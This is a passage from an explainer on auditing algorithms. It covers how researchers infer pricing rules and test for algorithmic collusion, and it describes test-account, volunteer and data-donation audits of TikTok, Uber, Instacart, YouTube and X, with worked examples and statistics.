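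But if the two sellers had undercut each other down to £32 by 2 a.m. every night, the program might have been resetting because it had reached a minimum price, not because of the time. To find out, the researcher needs a night when the rival stayed at £40. A program that resets at a set time would still jump to £45, while one that resets at a minimum price would stay at £39.99. The researcher should then test the rule by predicting prices in a week whose data wasn't used to find it.

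The rule would still not show what the owner intended. If the rival's program also undercuts by a penny, it will raise its price to £44.99 after the seller raises its own, and both will start the day with higher prices whether or not the owner planned it.

Chen and colleagues saw rules of this kind in their Amazon data. When the lowest competing price for one product was above about $9, Amazon seemed to match it. When the lowest competing price was below that, Amazon seemed to charge slightly more than the competitor. A single correlation over the whole period would not have separated the two parts of the rule.

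To work out how Amazon chose the offer in the Buy Box, they also trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on seven facts about each seller, including price, feedback and whether the seller was Amazon. It predicted the winner 75–85% of the time even for products with many sellers, whereas always picking the cheapest offer was right 50–60% of the time. The two measures of price had a combined weight of 0.69 out of 1, and being Amazon had a weight of 0.10. The weight on being Amazon could mean that Amazon favoured its own offers, as American Airlines did in SABRE, or that it does well on things outsiders can't see, such as sales volume, which Amazon says it also considers.

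Complicated price patterns can come from simple rules. Calzolari and Hanspach cite two studies that found this: *Algorithms in the Marketplace*, by Hanspach, Sapi and Wieting, which covers the online marketplace Bol.com, and Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2019), which covers online pharmacies. A familiar pattern doesn't identify a program either. Harrington (2024) notes that petrol prices often rise sharply and then drift down, over and over. On a chart, this looks much like undercutting and resetting.

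The rules of self-learning software are harder to infer, because it may respond to the same situation differently a month later even if nobody has changed the program. It also sets some prices as experiments.

### High prices with and without collusion

The German study also argued that the algorithms had learned *tacit collusion*, in which firms keep prices high without communicating. Competition can hold prices down because a firm that cuts its price wins customers from its rivals. If rivals match every cut within minutes, a cut wins almost no customers, and firms may stop cutting prices. In markets where both stations had adopted pricing algorithms, each became more likely to respond to the other's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to respond to an increase. Margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted the algorithms, which the study interpreted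 as a sign that the software had needed time to learn.

*Tacit Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) repeats a 2020 simulation by Calvano and colleagues in a different programming language, and confirms that learning algorithms reach prices above the competitive level, with profit gains of 70–90%. But in the simulation, the sellers' code was known and their costs were fixed by design. Outsiders watching a real market see the high price and have to guess the code and costs behind it.

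When prices rise together, the most common innocent explanation is a shared cost. If the wholesale price of petrol rises by five cents and every station in town adds five cents within the hour, the prices look the same as if the owners had agreed on the increase. Measuring margins over wholesale prices removes much of this problem, which is one reason the German study used margins. It doesn't account for costs the researcher can't see, such as a rise in local wages.

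Brown and MacKay show in a mathematical model that simple pricing algorithms can also raise prices, and therefore margins, when every firm is acting competitively. Suppose one shop updates its price once a week and its rival's software responds within minutes. The slower shop knows that its rival will respond to any price cut, so it has less reason to make one and sets a higher price. The faster shop can then charge more too.

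A recent petrol case shows how hard it is to tell from margins what caused them. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2025) studies a market in which competing firms had shared detailed, frequent price data. After an antitrust settlement, one firm lost access to its rivals' data, and price competition softened. The paper's explanation is that a firm that can't see its rivals' prices can't react to them, which commits it to its own price. An outsider who saw only the higher margins might have wrongly suspected that the firms had begun to share more information.

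Fortune (2026) reported in June on a lawsuit that accuses Kalibrate, a supplier of petrol-pricing software, of helping California stations fix prices. The complaint cites research that found average price increases of about 6 cents a gallon, and up to 30 cents where many stations used such software. It also describes a "restoration" tool that allegedly helps nearly all the stations in an area raise prices sharply at the same time. It would be difficult to tell from posted prices alone whether the tool had coordinated such an increase or the stations were all responding to a jump in costs. If the allegation is true, the better evidence is likely to be in the software's documentation.

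### A test based on regret

Regulators could avoid the question of intent by setting a standard for behaviour. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a statistical audit that any pricing algorithm can pass, whatever its code, if it comes close to making the most of market conditions. A colluding seller would fail because it passes up profit it could earn by undercutting its partners. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) builds on this proposal and contrasts it with San Francisco's outright ban on algorithms in rental pricing.

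The audit measures *calibrated regret*. It groups together all the rounds in which the seller charged a particular price, and calculates how much more the seller would have earned by charging the best single alternative in those rounds. It then adds up the groups and divides by the number of rounds:

$$R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p}\max_{p'}\sum_{t:\,p_t=p}\bigl[u_t(p')-u_t(p)\bigr]$$

Here *n* is the number of rounds, *p<sub>t</sub>* is the price charged in round *t*, and *u<sub>t</sub>(p′)* is the profit that price *p′* would have earned in that round with the rivals' prices held fixed. The grouping matters because a seller's choice of price reveals something about what it knew. If it charges £10 only when its rival does, the audit can test whether £10 was a good choice in those rounds.

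In an invented example, a shop sells phone cases for £6, £8 or £10. Its rival charges £10 on half the days and £8 on the other half, and the shop matches the rival's price each day.

| Rival's price | Shop's possible price | Cases sold | Profit if a case costs £2 | Profit if a case costs £5.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | £10 (charged) | 10 | £80 | £45 |
| £10 | £8 | 18 | £108 | £45 |
| £10 | £6 | 24 | £96 | £12 |
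| £8 | £10 | 6 | £48 | £27 |
| £8 | £8 (charged) | 10 | £60 | £25 |
| £8 | £6 | 14 | £56 | £7 |

If each case costs the shop £2, it earns £80 on each day that it charges £10, which is £28 less than the £108 it would have earned at £8. On the other days, £8 is its best choice. Its regret therefore averages £14 a day, as an auditor would expect from a shop keeping to an agreement.

If the auditor does not know the cost, the test uses the lowest regret that any single cost could produce, which favours the seller. In this example that cost is £5.50. Charging £10 alongside the rival is then as profitable as undercutting, and the shop loses only £2 on each of the other days, for an average of £1 a day. A shop that really paid £2 would therefore look much less suspicious, but its regret would still be above zero because no single cost makes both of its prices the best choice. If the shop had charged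 £10 every day alongside a rival who did the same, a cost of £5.50 would have reduced its regret to zero.

The table also contains figures that no price record would supply. On a day when the shop charged £10, nobody saw how many cases it would have sold at £8. To estimate this, the audit needs the shop to try other prices at random and to record the sales. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives the amount of data required. With probability 1 − δ, the test passes an algorithm whose regret is at most *r* and fails one whose regret is above 2*r*, provided that the number of rounds is of the order of

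$$\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{\alpha\, r}\right)^{2}\log\frac{k}{\delta}$$

where *k* is the number of possible prices, *p̄* is the highest of them, and α is the minimum probability of trying each one.

With five possible prices up to £10, a 5% minimum chance of trying each, a target regret of 50p and a 5% chance of error, the fraction in brackets is 50 divided by 0.025, or 2,000. Its square is 4 million, and multiplying by the logarithm of 100 gives about 18 million rounds. This is a rough guide because the formula leaves out a constant factor. The formula also describes how much data is sufficient, so less might be enough. A shop that repriced every 15 minutes would need more than 500 years to reach 18 million rounds, while a website that chose a price separately for each of 100,000 visitors a day would need about six months. Halving either the target regret or the minimum chance of trying each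 price would quadruple the number of rounds required.

High regret doesn't prove that a seller is colluding, although low regret is good evidence that it isn't. The regret calculation holds the rival's price fixed, so it counts the customers a price cut would attract, even though the rival would in practice win them back within minutes. The slower shop in Brown and MacKay's account could therefore fail the audit without colluding. A regulator might accept that, since customers pay the higher price whether or not the shop colluded.

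Hartline and colleagues suggest that sellers with good algorithms could adapt them to collect the data an audit needs. The seller must give the auditor its sales figures and the probability with which it chose each price, so an outsider with only the posted prices could not carry out the audit. The auditor does not need to read the algorithm's code.

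## Test accounts and coordinated shoppers

The Amazon and petrol studies used prices that everyone could see. But many systems show each user something different, such as a personal feed or an individual price. Researchers test what such a system responds to by experimenting on it with accounts they control, or with volunteers who all do the same thing at the same time.

### Running a test with accounts

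In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) examined whether TikTok shows left-wing and right-wing users different comments under the same video. They opened 25 new accounts and planned to train ten to look left-wing and ten to look right-wing, leaving five untrained as a control group. New accounts are nearly interchangeable, so if TikTok later treats the groups differently, the training is the likely cause.

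New accounts can still differ in ways the researchers didn't intend. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, a study of TikTok's phone app, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) reset the advertising identifier on each simulated phone and wiped the app's data before opening an account, because TikTok might otherwise have linked the new account to an earlier one.

The next step is to train the accounts. In a pilot, Yan and Wu's accounts watched many partisan videos, but this had little effect on what TikTok recommended. They then had each account search for five partisan channels by name each day for three days, and watch ten videos from each channel. The left-wing list included Kamala Harris and MSNBC, and the right-wing list included Donald Trump and Fox News. They matched the channels by type and, roughly, by number of followers, so that the two groups would differ in politics but not in how famous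 their channels were.

They then checked whether TikTok's recommendations matched the accounts' assigned politics. Without this check, identical comments could mean either that TikTok doesn't personalise comments or that the training had failed. An account passed if more than 35% of the videos recommended on its For You page, the app's main feed, were political and more of them matched its assigned side than the other side. Seventeen of the 20 trained accounts passed, four of them after extra training. On average, 45% of the left-wing accounts' recommendations were left-leaning and 5% were right-leaning. For the right-wing accounts, 41% were right-leaning and 6% were left-leaning.

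The check could itself have changed the accounts, because TikTok plays videos as soon as they load and treats watching as a sign of interest. So Yan and Wu's script requested the feed, read the identifiers of the first ten videos from the server's response, and ended the session immediately. The researchers watched the videos in a separate browser. Tapping "Share" reveals a video's web address, but TikTok might also count the tap as interest, so Kaplan and colleagues took the addresses from the app's network traffic.

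In some audits, the accounts keep liking videos while a script records the feed. This is closer to how people use the app, but those likes then help determine which videos the feed shows next.

### Measuring noise with twins

Two accounts with identical histories can get different results because the platform is testing a feature on some users, its servers are out of sync, or its recommendations include random picks. Researchers measure this noise using *twins*, accounts that they treat identically.

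In an invented example, a researcher trains two accounts on left-wing videos (L1 and L2) and two on right-wing videos (R1 and R2), then records each account's top ten recommendations. She does this on two platforms. The table shows how many videos in one account's top ten are missing from the other's.

| Pair of accounts | Platform X | Platform Y |
|---|---|---|
| L1 and L2 (twins) | 3 | 3 |
| R1 and R2 (twins) | 5 | 5 |
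| L1 and R1 | 4 | 7 |
| L1 and R2 | 3 | 8 |
| L2 and R1 | 5 | 6 |
| L2 and R2 | 4 | 7 |

On platform X, a left-wing and a right-wing account differ by four videos on average, but so do the twins, so there is no sign that politics makes any difference. If she had opened only L1 and R1, she might have reported that 40% of the feed depended on the user's politics. On platform Y, opposing accounts differ by seven videos, three more than the noise.

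Yan and Wu made this comparison with a statistic called ANOSIM (analysis of similarities). It ranks all pairs of accounts from most to least alike, then compares the average rank of pairs from different groups, *r<sub>B</sub>*, with the average rank of pairs from the same group, *r<sub>W</sub>*:

$$R=\frac{r_B-r_W}{N(N-1)/4}$$

Here *N* is the number of accounts. *R* is about 0 if opposing accounts differ no more than twins do, and 1 if every opposing pair differs more than every pair of twins. In the example, *R* is 0 on platform X and 1 on platform Y.

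Even an *R* of 1 is weak evidence with only four accounts. To check how easily it could arise by chance, the researcher regroups the accounts in every possible way and recalculates *R* each time. Four accounts can form two pairs in only three ways, so even if the training had no effect, a result as strong as platform Y's would occur one time in three. Four accounts on each side can be grouped in 35 ways, and Yan and Wu's nine left-wing and eight right-wing accounts can be grouped in 24,310.

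### Uber's surge prices

A test of Uber at first found no random differences between identical accounts. In *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber*, Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2015) studied surge pricing, in which Uber multiplied its usual fares, for example by 1.5, when demand was high. They wrote a script that imitated the passenger app and opened 43 accounts, each of which needed a credit card. The accounts never booked a ride, but every five seconds each one sent Uber a location the researchers chose. Uber's reply listed the eight nearest cars of each type, the expected wait and the surge multiplier.

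The researchers first put all 43 accounts in the same place for an hour, and repeated this in various parts of Manhattan and San Francisco. Each time, every account showed the same cars, wait times and multipliers. So if accounts in different places later showed different prices, location was the likely reason.

These trials also tested whether 43 extra users might push prices up. When the researchers put the accounts in places where they expected no surge, such as a residential area at 4 a.m., the multiplier stayed at 1 for the whole hour. Chen and Wilson report in *Observing Algorithmic Marketplaces In-the-Wild* that they ran this trial many times and never saw a surge.

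In April 2015 they spread the accounts in a grid over midtown Manhattan for two weeks, then moved them to downtown San Francisco for another two. They had no record of how many Uber cars were really there, so they tested the method on New York taxis, whose ride records were public. They built a simulator that returned the eight nearest taxis, as Uber's app did with its cars. A grid of simulated users found 97% of the taxis and 95% of the moments when a taxi dropped out of view. The researchers used these disappearances to count bookings.

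The researchers inferred much of Uber's rule from the prices. Uber updated the multiplier every five minutes. The researchers mapped the areas that Uber priced separately by grouping neighbouring points whose multipliers always matched. The multiplier tended to rise when bookings over the previous five minutes came close to the number of available cars, and when waits grew longer. Near Times Square, passengers could have got a lower price 10–20% of the time by walking to the next area.

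The researchers could not recover the formula. Their models used the current multiplier, wait times and the gap between supply and demand, and explained 37–57% of the variation in the next multiplier. They suspected Uber also used data outsiders couldn't see. For example, the app didn't show how many people had wanted a ride and failed to get one.

The grid also exposed a bug that made the multiplier change for 20 or 30 seconds and then change back. In February 2015, 90% of surges had lasted for a multiple of five minutes. In April, 40% lasted less than a minute because of these brief changes. About 90% of the brief changes reached only one of the 43 accounts, and none reached more than five. With a single account, nobody could have told whether a change affected one customer or the whole area.

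A bug was giving random customers out-of-date multipliers, so customers in the same place were now getting different prices. During each blip, the multiplier was the one from the previous five minutes. The researchers sent their logs to Uber in August, and its engineers found the bug. Until then, the different prices could have been a sign of price discrimination.

### Instacart's price experiments

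A price may also depend on a customer's past purchases, which a new test account doesn't have. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) used real shoppers to test Instacart, an American grocery delivery company. The advocacy group worked with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union to recruit them.

The researchers held five sessions in September 2025, each for a different Safeway or Target store. Volunteers met on a video call or, in one session, in a conference room. Everyone in a session selected the same store on Instacart, put the same 18 to 20 items in their baskets, sent in screenshots of the prices, and left without buying anything. They shopped at the same time because prices also change from day to day. In all, 437 people took part, but the analysis covers 193 because many screenshots were incomplete or showed the wrong item or store.

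About 74% of the items had more than one price, and some had five. Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. At a Safeway in Seattle, 8% of shoppers saw a box of Wheat Thins crackers for $3.99, while 62% saw it for $4.89. The total price of a basket varied by about 7% on average. The Seattle basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, depending on the shopper.

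At a Target in Saint Paul, nearly every shopper fell into one of seven groups, and members of a group saw the same price for every item. If glitches had caused the price differences, few shoppers should have had the same combination of prices, so the pattern suggests that Instacart was assigning shoppers to price groups. The company confirmed that it was running price experiments.

The estimate of what this costs a family is weaker. Groundwork Collaborative applied the 7% to a yearly grocery bill of $17,424 and got about $1,200. A family would pay that much more than another only if it got one of the most expensive baskets every week and the other always got one of the cheapest. Instacart described its tests as short and random. If that is right, most families would move between groups over the year.

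The researchers also looked for a link between the prices and the shoppers' age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart, and found none. This fits Instacart's statement that it assigned customers at random, without using personal data. But the analysis averaged only about 40 shoppers per store, with just 14 in the conference-room session, and the researchers had no shopping histories for the Safeway sessions. They would probably have noticed if older people were paying 10% more, but might have missed a difference of 1%. The volunteers also weren't typical customers, since many were active members of Consumer Reports.

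Instacart replied that only ten retailers ran such tests, that retailers set their own prices, and that most customers saw the standard price. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge to cover its own costs, and had been testing how large that charge should be. The shoppers could not have learned any of this from their screens.

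On 22 December 2025, Instacart said it was ending the programme (Fortune, 2025). Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* credits the joint investigation with the change. Instacart promised that two families buying the same items from the same store at the same time would see the same prices, although retailers could still charge different prices at different stores and offer promotions. Volunteers could check this promise by repeating the test, if they separated ordinary prices from promotions.

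They would still not learn how the company set its prices. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Instacart and eight other companies to document the data and tools they use to set prices, according to *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026). The orders are part of a market study and do not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

### Comments on TikTok

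After training and checking their accounts, Yan and Wu used 22 of them to open 65 videos about the 2024 US election and record the comments. They found that an account's politics made no detectable difference to which comments appeared in the top ten. Accounts from opposing sides differed no more than accounts from the same side. To measure the difference between two accounts, they divided the number of comments shown to only one of them by the number shown to at least one. For two lists of ten with nine comments in common, this comes to 2/11, or about 0.18. The average was below 0.08 for every video, so more than half of the pairs must have been shown the same ten comments.

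This null result is informative because the accounts had passed the check on their main feeds, which showed that TikTok was already using their politics to choose videos.

The order of the comments did differ between the two sides on some videos. On most videos, opposing accounts saw orders about as similar as those seen by accounts on the same side, but *R* was above 0.25 on more than a quarter of them. For each video in one group of 14, shuffling the accounts' labels produced a difference as large as the real one less than 1% of the time. Yan and Wu chose this group partly for its high *R* values, which makes the result look stronger than it is, but chance alone would produce fewer than one such video among 65 videos, on average.

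It's much less clear whether the reordering favours comments that a user would agree with. Yan and Wu could test this on only five videos, all from the broadcaster C-SPAN. On one of them, right-wing accounts saw more right-leaning comments near the top. The results for left-leaning comments went in both directions. Yan and Wu ran 100 tests, covering ten positions for each side's comments on each video, and about five would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. They call this part of the study exploratory.

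The study's main weakness is that the videos were about five months old and their comment sections were no longer changing much. The results may differ for comments on breaking news. The accounts also never liked anything or followed anyone, so the training may have been weaker than a real user's history.

### Advertising to minors

The European Union's Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing minors ads based on profiling, which includes using a person's behaviour to predict their interests. The Act counts something as an ad only if the platform is paid to promote it, so an influencer's video praising a shampoo doesn't count if the company paid only the influencer. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether TikTok followed the ban and what minors saw that the ban doesn't cover.

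The researchers paired an account registered as a 16- or 17-year-old with one registered as a 20- or 21-year-old. The two accounts in each pair shared a gender, a location and an interest, which was beauty, fitness or gaming. The researchers dropped a fourth pair, whose interest was politics, because their software classified its videos poorly. The accounts used TikTok for an hour a day over ten days in December 2025, through internet connections in Germany. They liked and bookmarked every video on their topic and skipped the rest. An AI model then examined all 7,095 videos and classified 1,346 as ads. In a sample, about 90% of its labels for the type of ad matched the researchers' own.

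| Account | Paid TikTok ads | Of these, on the account's topic | Influencer and brand posts | Of these, on the account's topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, 16 | 21 | 1 | 148 | 136 |
| Beauty, 21 | 6 | 2 | 240 | 154 |
| Fitness, 17 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 40 |
| Fitness, 20 | 301 | 58 | 233 | 214 |
| Gaming, 16 | 7 | 3 | 44 | 41 |
| Gaming, 21 | 208 | 49 | 93 | 82 |

Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok complies with the ban, because minors saw few paid ads and those ads did not consistently match the minors' interests. But the three minors saw only 28 paid ads between them, which is too few to rule out profiling.

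The study also used only one account for each age and interest, so it can't show how much two 17-year-old fitness fans' accounts would have differed from each other. The adult fitness account received 301 paid ads and the minor's received none, but for beauty, the minor's account received more than the adult's. The paper's significance tests treat each ad as a separate observation, although all 301 fitness ads came from one account's feed.

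The result for influencer and brand posts is much stronger. For the fitness minor, 40 of 45 such posts were about fitness, compared with 10 of 192 for the other two minors, a gap of 84 percentage points. The gaps for the beauty and gaming minors were 86 and 93 points. Noise between twins is unlikely to explain gaps that large.

But these posts are ordinary videos, and TikTok's recommender would normally show fitness videos to an account that liked all of them. The influencer and brand posts shown to the adults also mostly matched their interests. To show that the recommender treats commercial posts differently, the researchers would need to compare them with non-commercial videos in the same feeds. Their legal argument doesn't depend on this, since personalised advertising reaches minors either way.

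### Drift and user controls

Two further audits looked at how TikTok's feed changes over time. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) used 68 accounts to test whether the feed pushes people towards divisive subjects or more one-sided views. The subjects were US politics, vaccines, climate change and the theory that the Earth is flat. Sixty-four of the accounts each took one side of one subject, with eight accounts per side, and the researchers split these 64 evenly between two parts of the study. They used a language model to choose whether an account should like or skip each video, based on the video's description and audio transcript.

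In one part of the study, 32 accounts began by watching videos on their assigned subject. For the next 15 days, they liked videos that took their side, along with any cooking videos that TikTok recommended. The eight accounts assigned to each subject saw very different amounts of it:

| Subject | Videos on the subject |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat Earth | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

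Cooking videos gradually came to dominate every feed except those of the politics accounts. Pecher and colleagues see this as a sign that TikTok suppresses subjects prone to misinformation. The feeds would look the same if TikTok had more popular cooking videos to offer, or if its system was responding to the accounts' own likes. The researchers argue that popularity can't be the whole explanation, because hashtags about vaccines and US politics are used about equally often. But none of the accounts interested in climate change or vaccines skipped the cooking videos, so it's hard to tell suppression from a response to the likes.

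The study found no drift towards either side among the accounts that followed only one side of US politics. They mostly kept seeing videos from the side they had started with.

Another four accounts liked political videos from both sides for nine days in January 2026. On a scale from 1 (all videos support right-wing politics) to −1 (all oppose it), their feeds moved from about −0.7 to −0.8. That is a small change in very few accounts, and Pecher and colleagues say that news events at the time may have contributed. They also note that some earlier audits found TikTok favouring right-leaning content. Such an audit describes a platform only during the period studied, and the algorithm and the supply of videos may have changed since.

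Kaplan and colleagues tested whether users can get rid of a subject they no longer want to see. Their twins were unusually exact. They let one account scroll through 200 videos, watching all those on its topic, and then copied its feed history to new accounts by simulating the network traffic it had sent to TikTok. They report that TikTok's feed algorithm treated the copies indistinguishably. This let them apply different treatments to accounts with the same past:

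1. The original account searches for a topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting), watches 25 of the results, then scrolls through 200 videos in its feed.
2. The researchers make four copies. Over the next 200 videos, two of them skip everything, while the other two watch each video on the topic and then mark it "Not Interested".
3. For a final 200 videos, one copy from each pair starts watching the topic again, while its twin carries on as before.

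They ran this five times for each topic, alongside untrained accounts for comparison. Skipping videos and pressing "Not Interested" both reduced unwanted content. "Not Interested" usually worked better, even though these accounts first watched the videos, which TikTok might have counted as interest. Users may have trouble finding the button because it appears only in the "Share" menu or after a long press on the video.

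When accounts went back to watching the topic, many of their feeds filled with it again. This was more common for cooking and fitness than for sports betting. It would be a serious failure of the controls for someone trying to quit gambling, but someone who has started watching cooking videos again may want more of them. The main limitation is that each account had only one interest and had seen only a few hundred videos.

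### An unexpected result on YouTube

Training a test account can affect its recommendations in ways researchers don't expect. Parents in Kyrgyzstan worry that YouTube encourages their children to speak Russian instead of Kyrgyz. In *Empire Amplifier*, Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) tested this with accounts that imitated children, and had research assistants label the languages in 10,741 videos. Accounts that had watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons tended to get fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than accounts that had watched nothing. The results were similar in the capital, where many people speak Russian, and in a village where few do.

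One possible explanation is that YouTube's system responded more to the videos being cartoons than to their being in Kyrgyz. In searches, the tilt towards Russian was stronger for terms related to children's interests. An account that watches Kyrgyz cartoons differs from a new account in both language and subject, so comparing the two doesn't show which mattered. Accounts that watched Kyrgyz programmes for adults, or Russian cartoons, would help to separate the effects of language and subject.

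### What random assignment can establish

If researchers randomly assign identical new accounts to different training, and the groups then differ by more than identically trained accounts do, the training caused the difference. Passive observation rarely supports such a firm conclusion. In their Amazon study, Chen and colleagues couldn't always tell which of two sellers was following the other.

Yan and Wu showed that searching for and watching certain channels can change the order of comments under some videos. They didn't show that being conservative has this effect, since conservatives differ from liberals in many other ways that TikTok could detect. Researchers also can't use new accounts with a single interest to estimate how often ordinary users see reordered comments, because real people have longer and more varied histories.

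Random assignment also doesn't reveal what the operator wanted. If TikTok reorders comments by politics, it may be trying to please users with views they share, or to provoke them into replying. Or its system may have learned the pattern from past clicks without anyone at the company intending it.

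## Records collected from real users

Test accounts show how a platform responds to a particular history, but few real users have a similar one. To find out what people see, researchers collect records from volunteers. They ask volunteers for copies of the data a platform holds about them, save the feed with software on the volunteers' computers, or change the feed and measure the effect. The results have sometimes conflicted with those from test accounts.

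### Data donation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Large platforms provide this copy as a downloadable file, which on TikTok lists the videos the user watched and when. In *data donation*, volunteers download their file and pass on the parts a study needs. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) describes tools for this, some of which extract those parts on the volunteer's own device, so the rest never reaches the researchers.

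A group of German researchers and journalists collected TikTok histories this way around the federal election of February 2025. *Political content and news exposure of German TikTok users* (Wedel, Pfiffner et al., 2026) analysed 624 of them. In the two months before the vote, on average, about 5% of the videos in a history were political and about 1% came from established news organisations. Most of the political videos matched the user's stated preferences, and populist or right-wing content was not disproportionately common.

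The volunteers were far from typical voters. About 80% of the project's 681 donors supported the Greens or the Left Party, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung, one of the newspapers involved. Many people also drop out before donating anything. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of more than 900 German Facebook users in which about 80% said they were willing to donate, but only a third of those did, or roughly a quarter of the people asked.

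The files can also have gaps. In *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025), Karnam, Dash and colleagues had bots watch videos and compared full logs of the bots' activity with the files the platforms supplied. TikTok's files contained every video and YouTube's contained 99.5%, but Instagram's left out everything watched in its feed of short videos. Some TikTok users got about six months of history and others about fifteen, while Instagram supplied two weeks at most. TikTok's file also doesn't show which videos were ads or how long each video was watched, so *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) had to infer viewing durations from the timestamps.

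A watch history also leaves out videos the platform offered but the user ignored. This matters less on TikTok, which plays one video after another, than on YouTube, where people choose from a page of suggestions.

Even a complete history doesn't separate the user's choices from the system's. In donated TikTok histories from before the 2024 US election, men were 12.5% more likely than women to see videos about Trump. Damon McCoy, who co-directs the project that held the data, said it was an open question how much of this came from the algorithm and how much from what people wanted, according to NYU's *What's in your TikTok feed?*

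Counting clicks on recommendations also doesn't show how many visits the recommendations caused. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of an Amazon customer who is looking at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. If the customer would have searched for a hat anyway, the recommendation didn't cause the visit to the hat's page.

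### Comparing two feeds for the same person

Researchers can get around part of this problem on X, because it has offered users both a feed ranked by its algorithm and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited American users through a survey company in the summer of 2023. Several hundred of them ran a *browser extension*, a small program that can read or alter web pages. The extension saved the first 100 posts from each of their two feeds.

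| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Share of algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Both feeds belong to the same person, so differences between people can't explain the gaps. But the algorithmic feed still depends on what that person clicked on in the past.

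*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) used a similar set of paired feeds, collected in February 2023, to examine why right-leaning accounts did better under Twitter's algorithm. The researchers matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 left-leaning ones. The account of Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these participants and the algorithmic feeds of 179. Accounts gained visibility if Musk replied to them or reposted them, or if they posted more agitating content. Once the researchers controlled for these factors and for verification status, the advantage of right-leaning accounts disappeared.

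This suggests that the algorithm did not use political leaning directly. It is weaker evidence about whether anyone meant to favour the right, because a company could do that by boosting the accounts its owner liked.

### Experiments on volunteers' feeds

Gauthier and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they paid participants to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed it. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

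This is probably because people exposed to the algorithm began following conservative activists, whose posts then kept appearing in their chronological feeds. If so, a chronological feed doesn't show what users would have seen had they never been exposed to the algorithm, and the table may understate the algorithm's effect. The people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the survey didn't measure.

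An extension can also rewrite the feed, so researchers can test rankings that the platform doesn't offer. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment of this kind with 1,256 people on X. The extension sent each batch of posts to a server, where a language model picked out those expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. Moving these posts down the feed made people feel about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale.

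In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal rankings or to one of five alternatives, such as a feed with added news from a range of reliable sources. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 3,739 answered the final survey, although those who left did not differ measurably from those who stayed. The extension worked only on desktop computers.

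These two experiments measure how a different ranking would affect people. They reveal little about the platform's own ranking rule beyond a record of what appeared in the unaltered feeds.

In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025) had 68 people browse TikTok for two ten-minute sessions and secretly hid a few randomly chosen videos in one session. Hiding even a small number made the experience worse. The study also drew on donated histories covering 2.65 million videos and found that recommendations did not reflect what users had just done. Many users believe that a like immediately changes what comes next, and a test account that relies on this belief might train the feed less than its designers expect.

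### The German election on TikTok

The campaign group Global Witness tested TikTok with new accounts shortly before the same German election and got very different results from those of Wedel and colleagues. To make the accounts look interested in politics but neutral, it followed four major parties and their leaders and viewed five recent posts from each. Nieman Lab's *In Germany, social media algorithms are pumping out huge amounts of far-right* (2025) reports that 78% of the partisan content TikTok then recommended supported the far-right AfD, which was polling at about 20%. TikTok objected that a few test accounts were not representative, according to Mezha.Media (2025).

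Both findings could be right. The 78% is a share of partisan videos only, and those might be a small part of an ordinary feed. The donors mostly supported left-wing parties, and TikTok had months of evidence about their tastes. It could have shown them left-wing videos while favouring the AfD for people whose politics it didn't know. Neither study can test this, since the donors included few people like the neutral test accounts. The AfD and its supporters may also have posted more videos, or more popular ones.

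The studies differ even more on the amount of politics. Democracy Reporting International used five test users, some with party leanings, who scrolled through TikTok and Instagram for half an hour a day in the week before the vote. Of the 1,000 videos collected, 431 (43%) were about the election, while only 5% of the videos in donated histories were political. Timing may explain part of the gap, because political content increased as the vote approached. Even so, 43% would be a large overestimate for ordinary users.

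### Why accounts that follow every suggestion can drift

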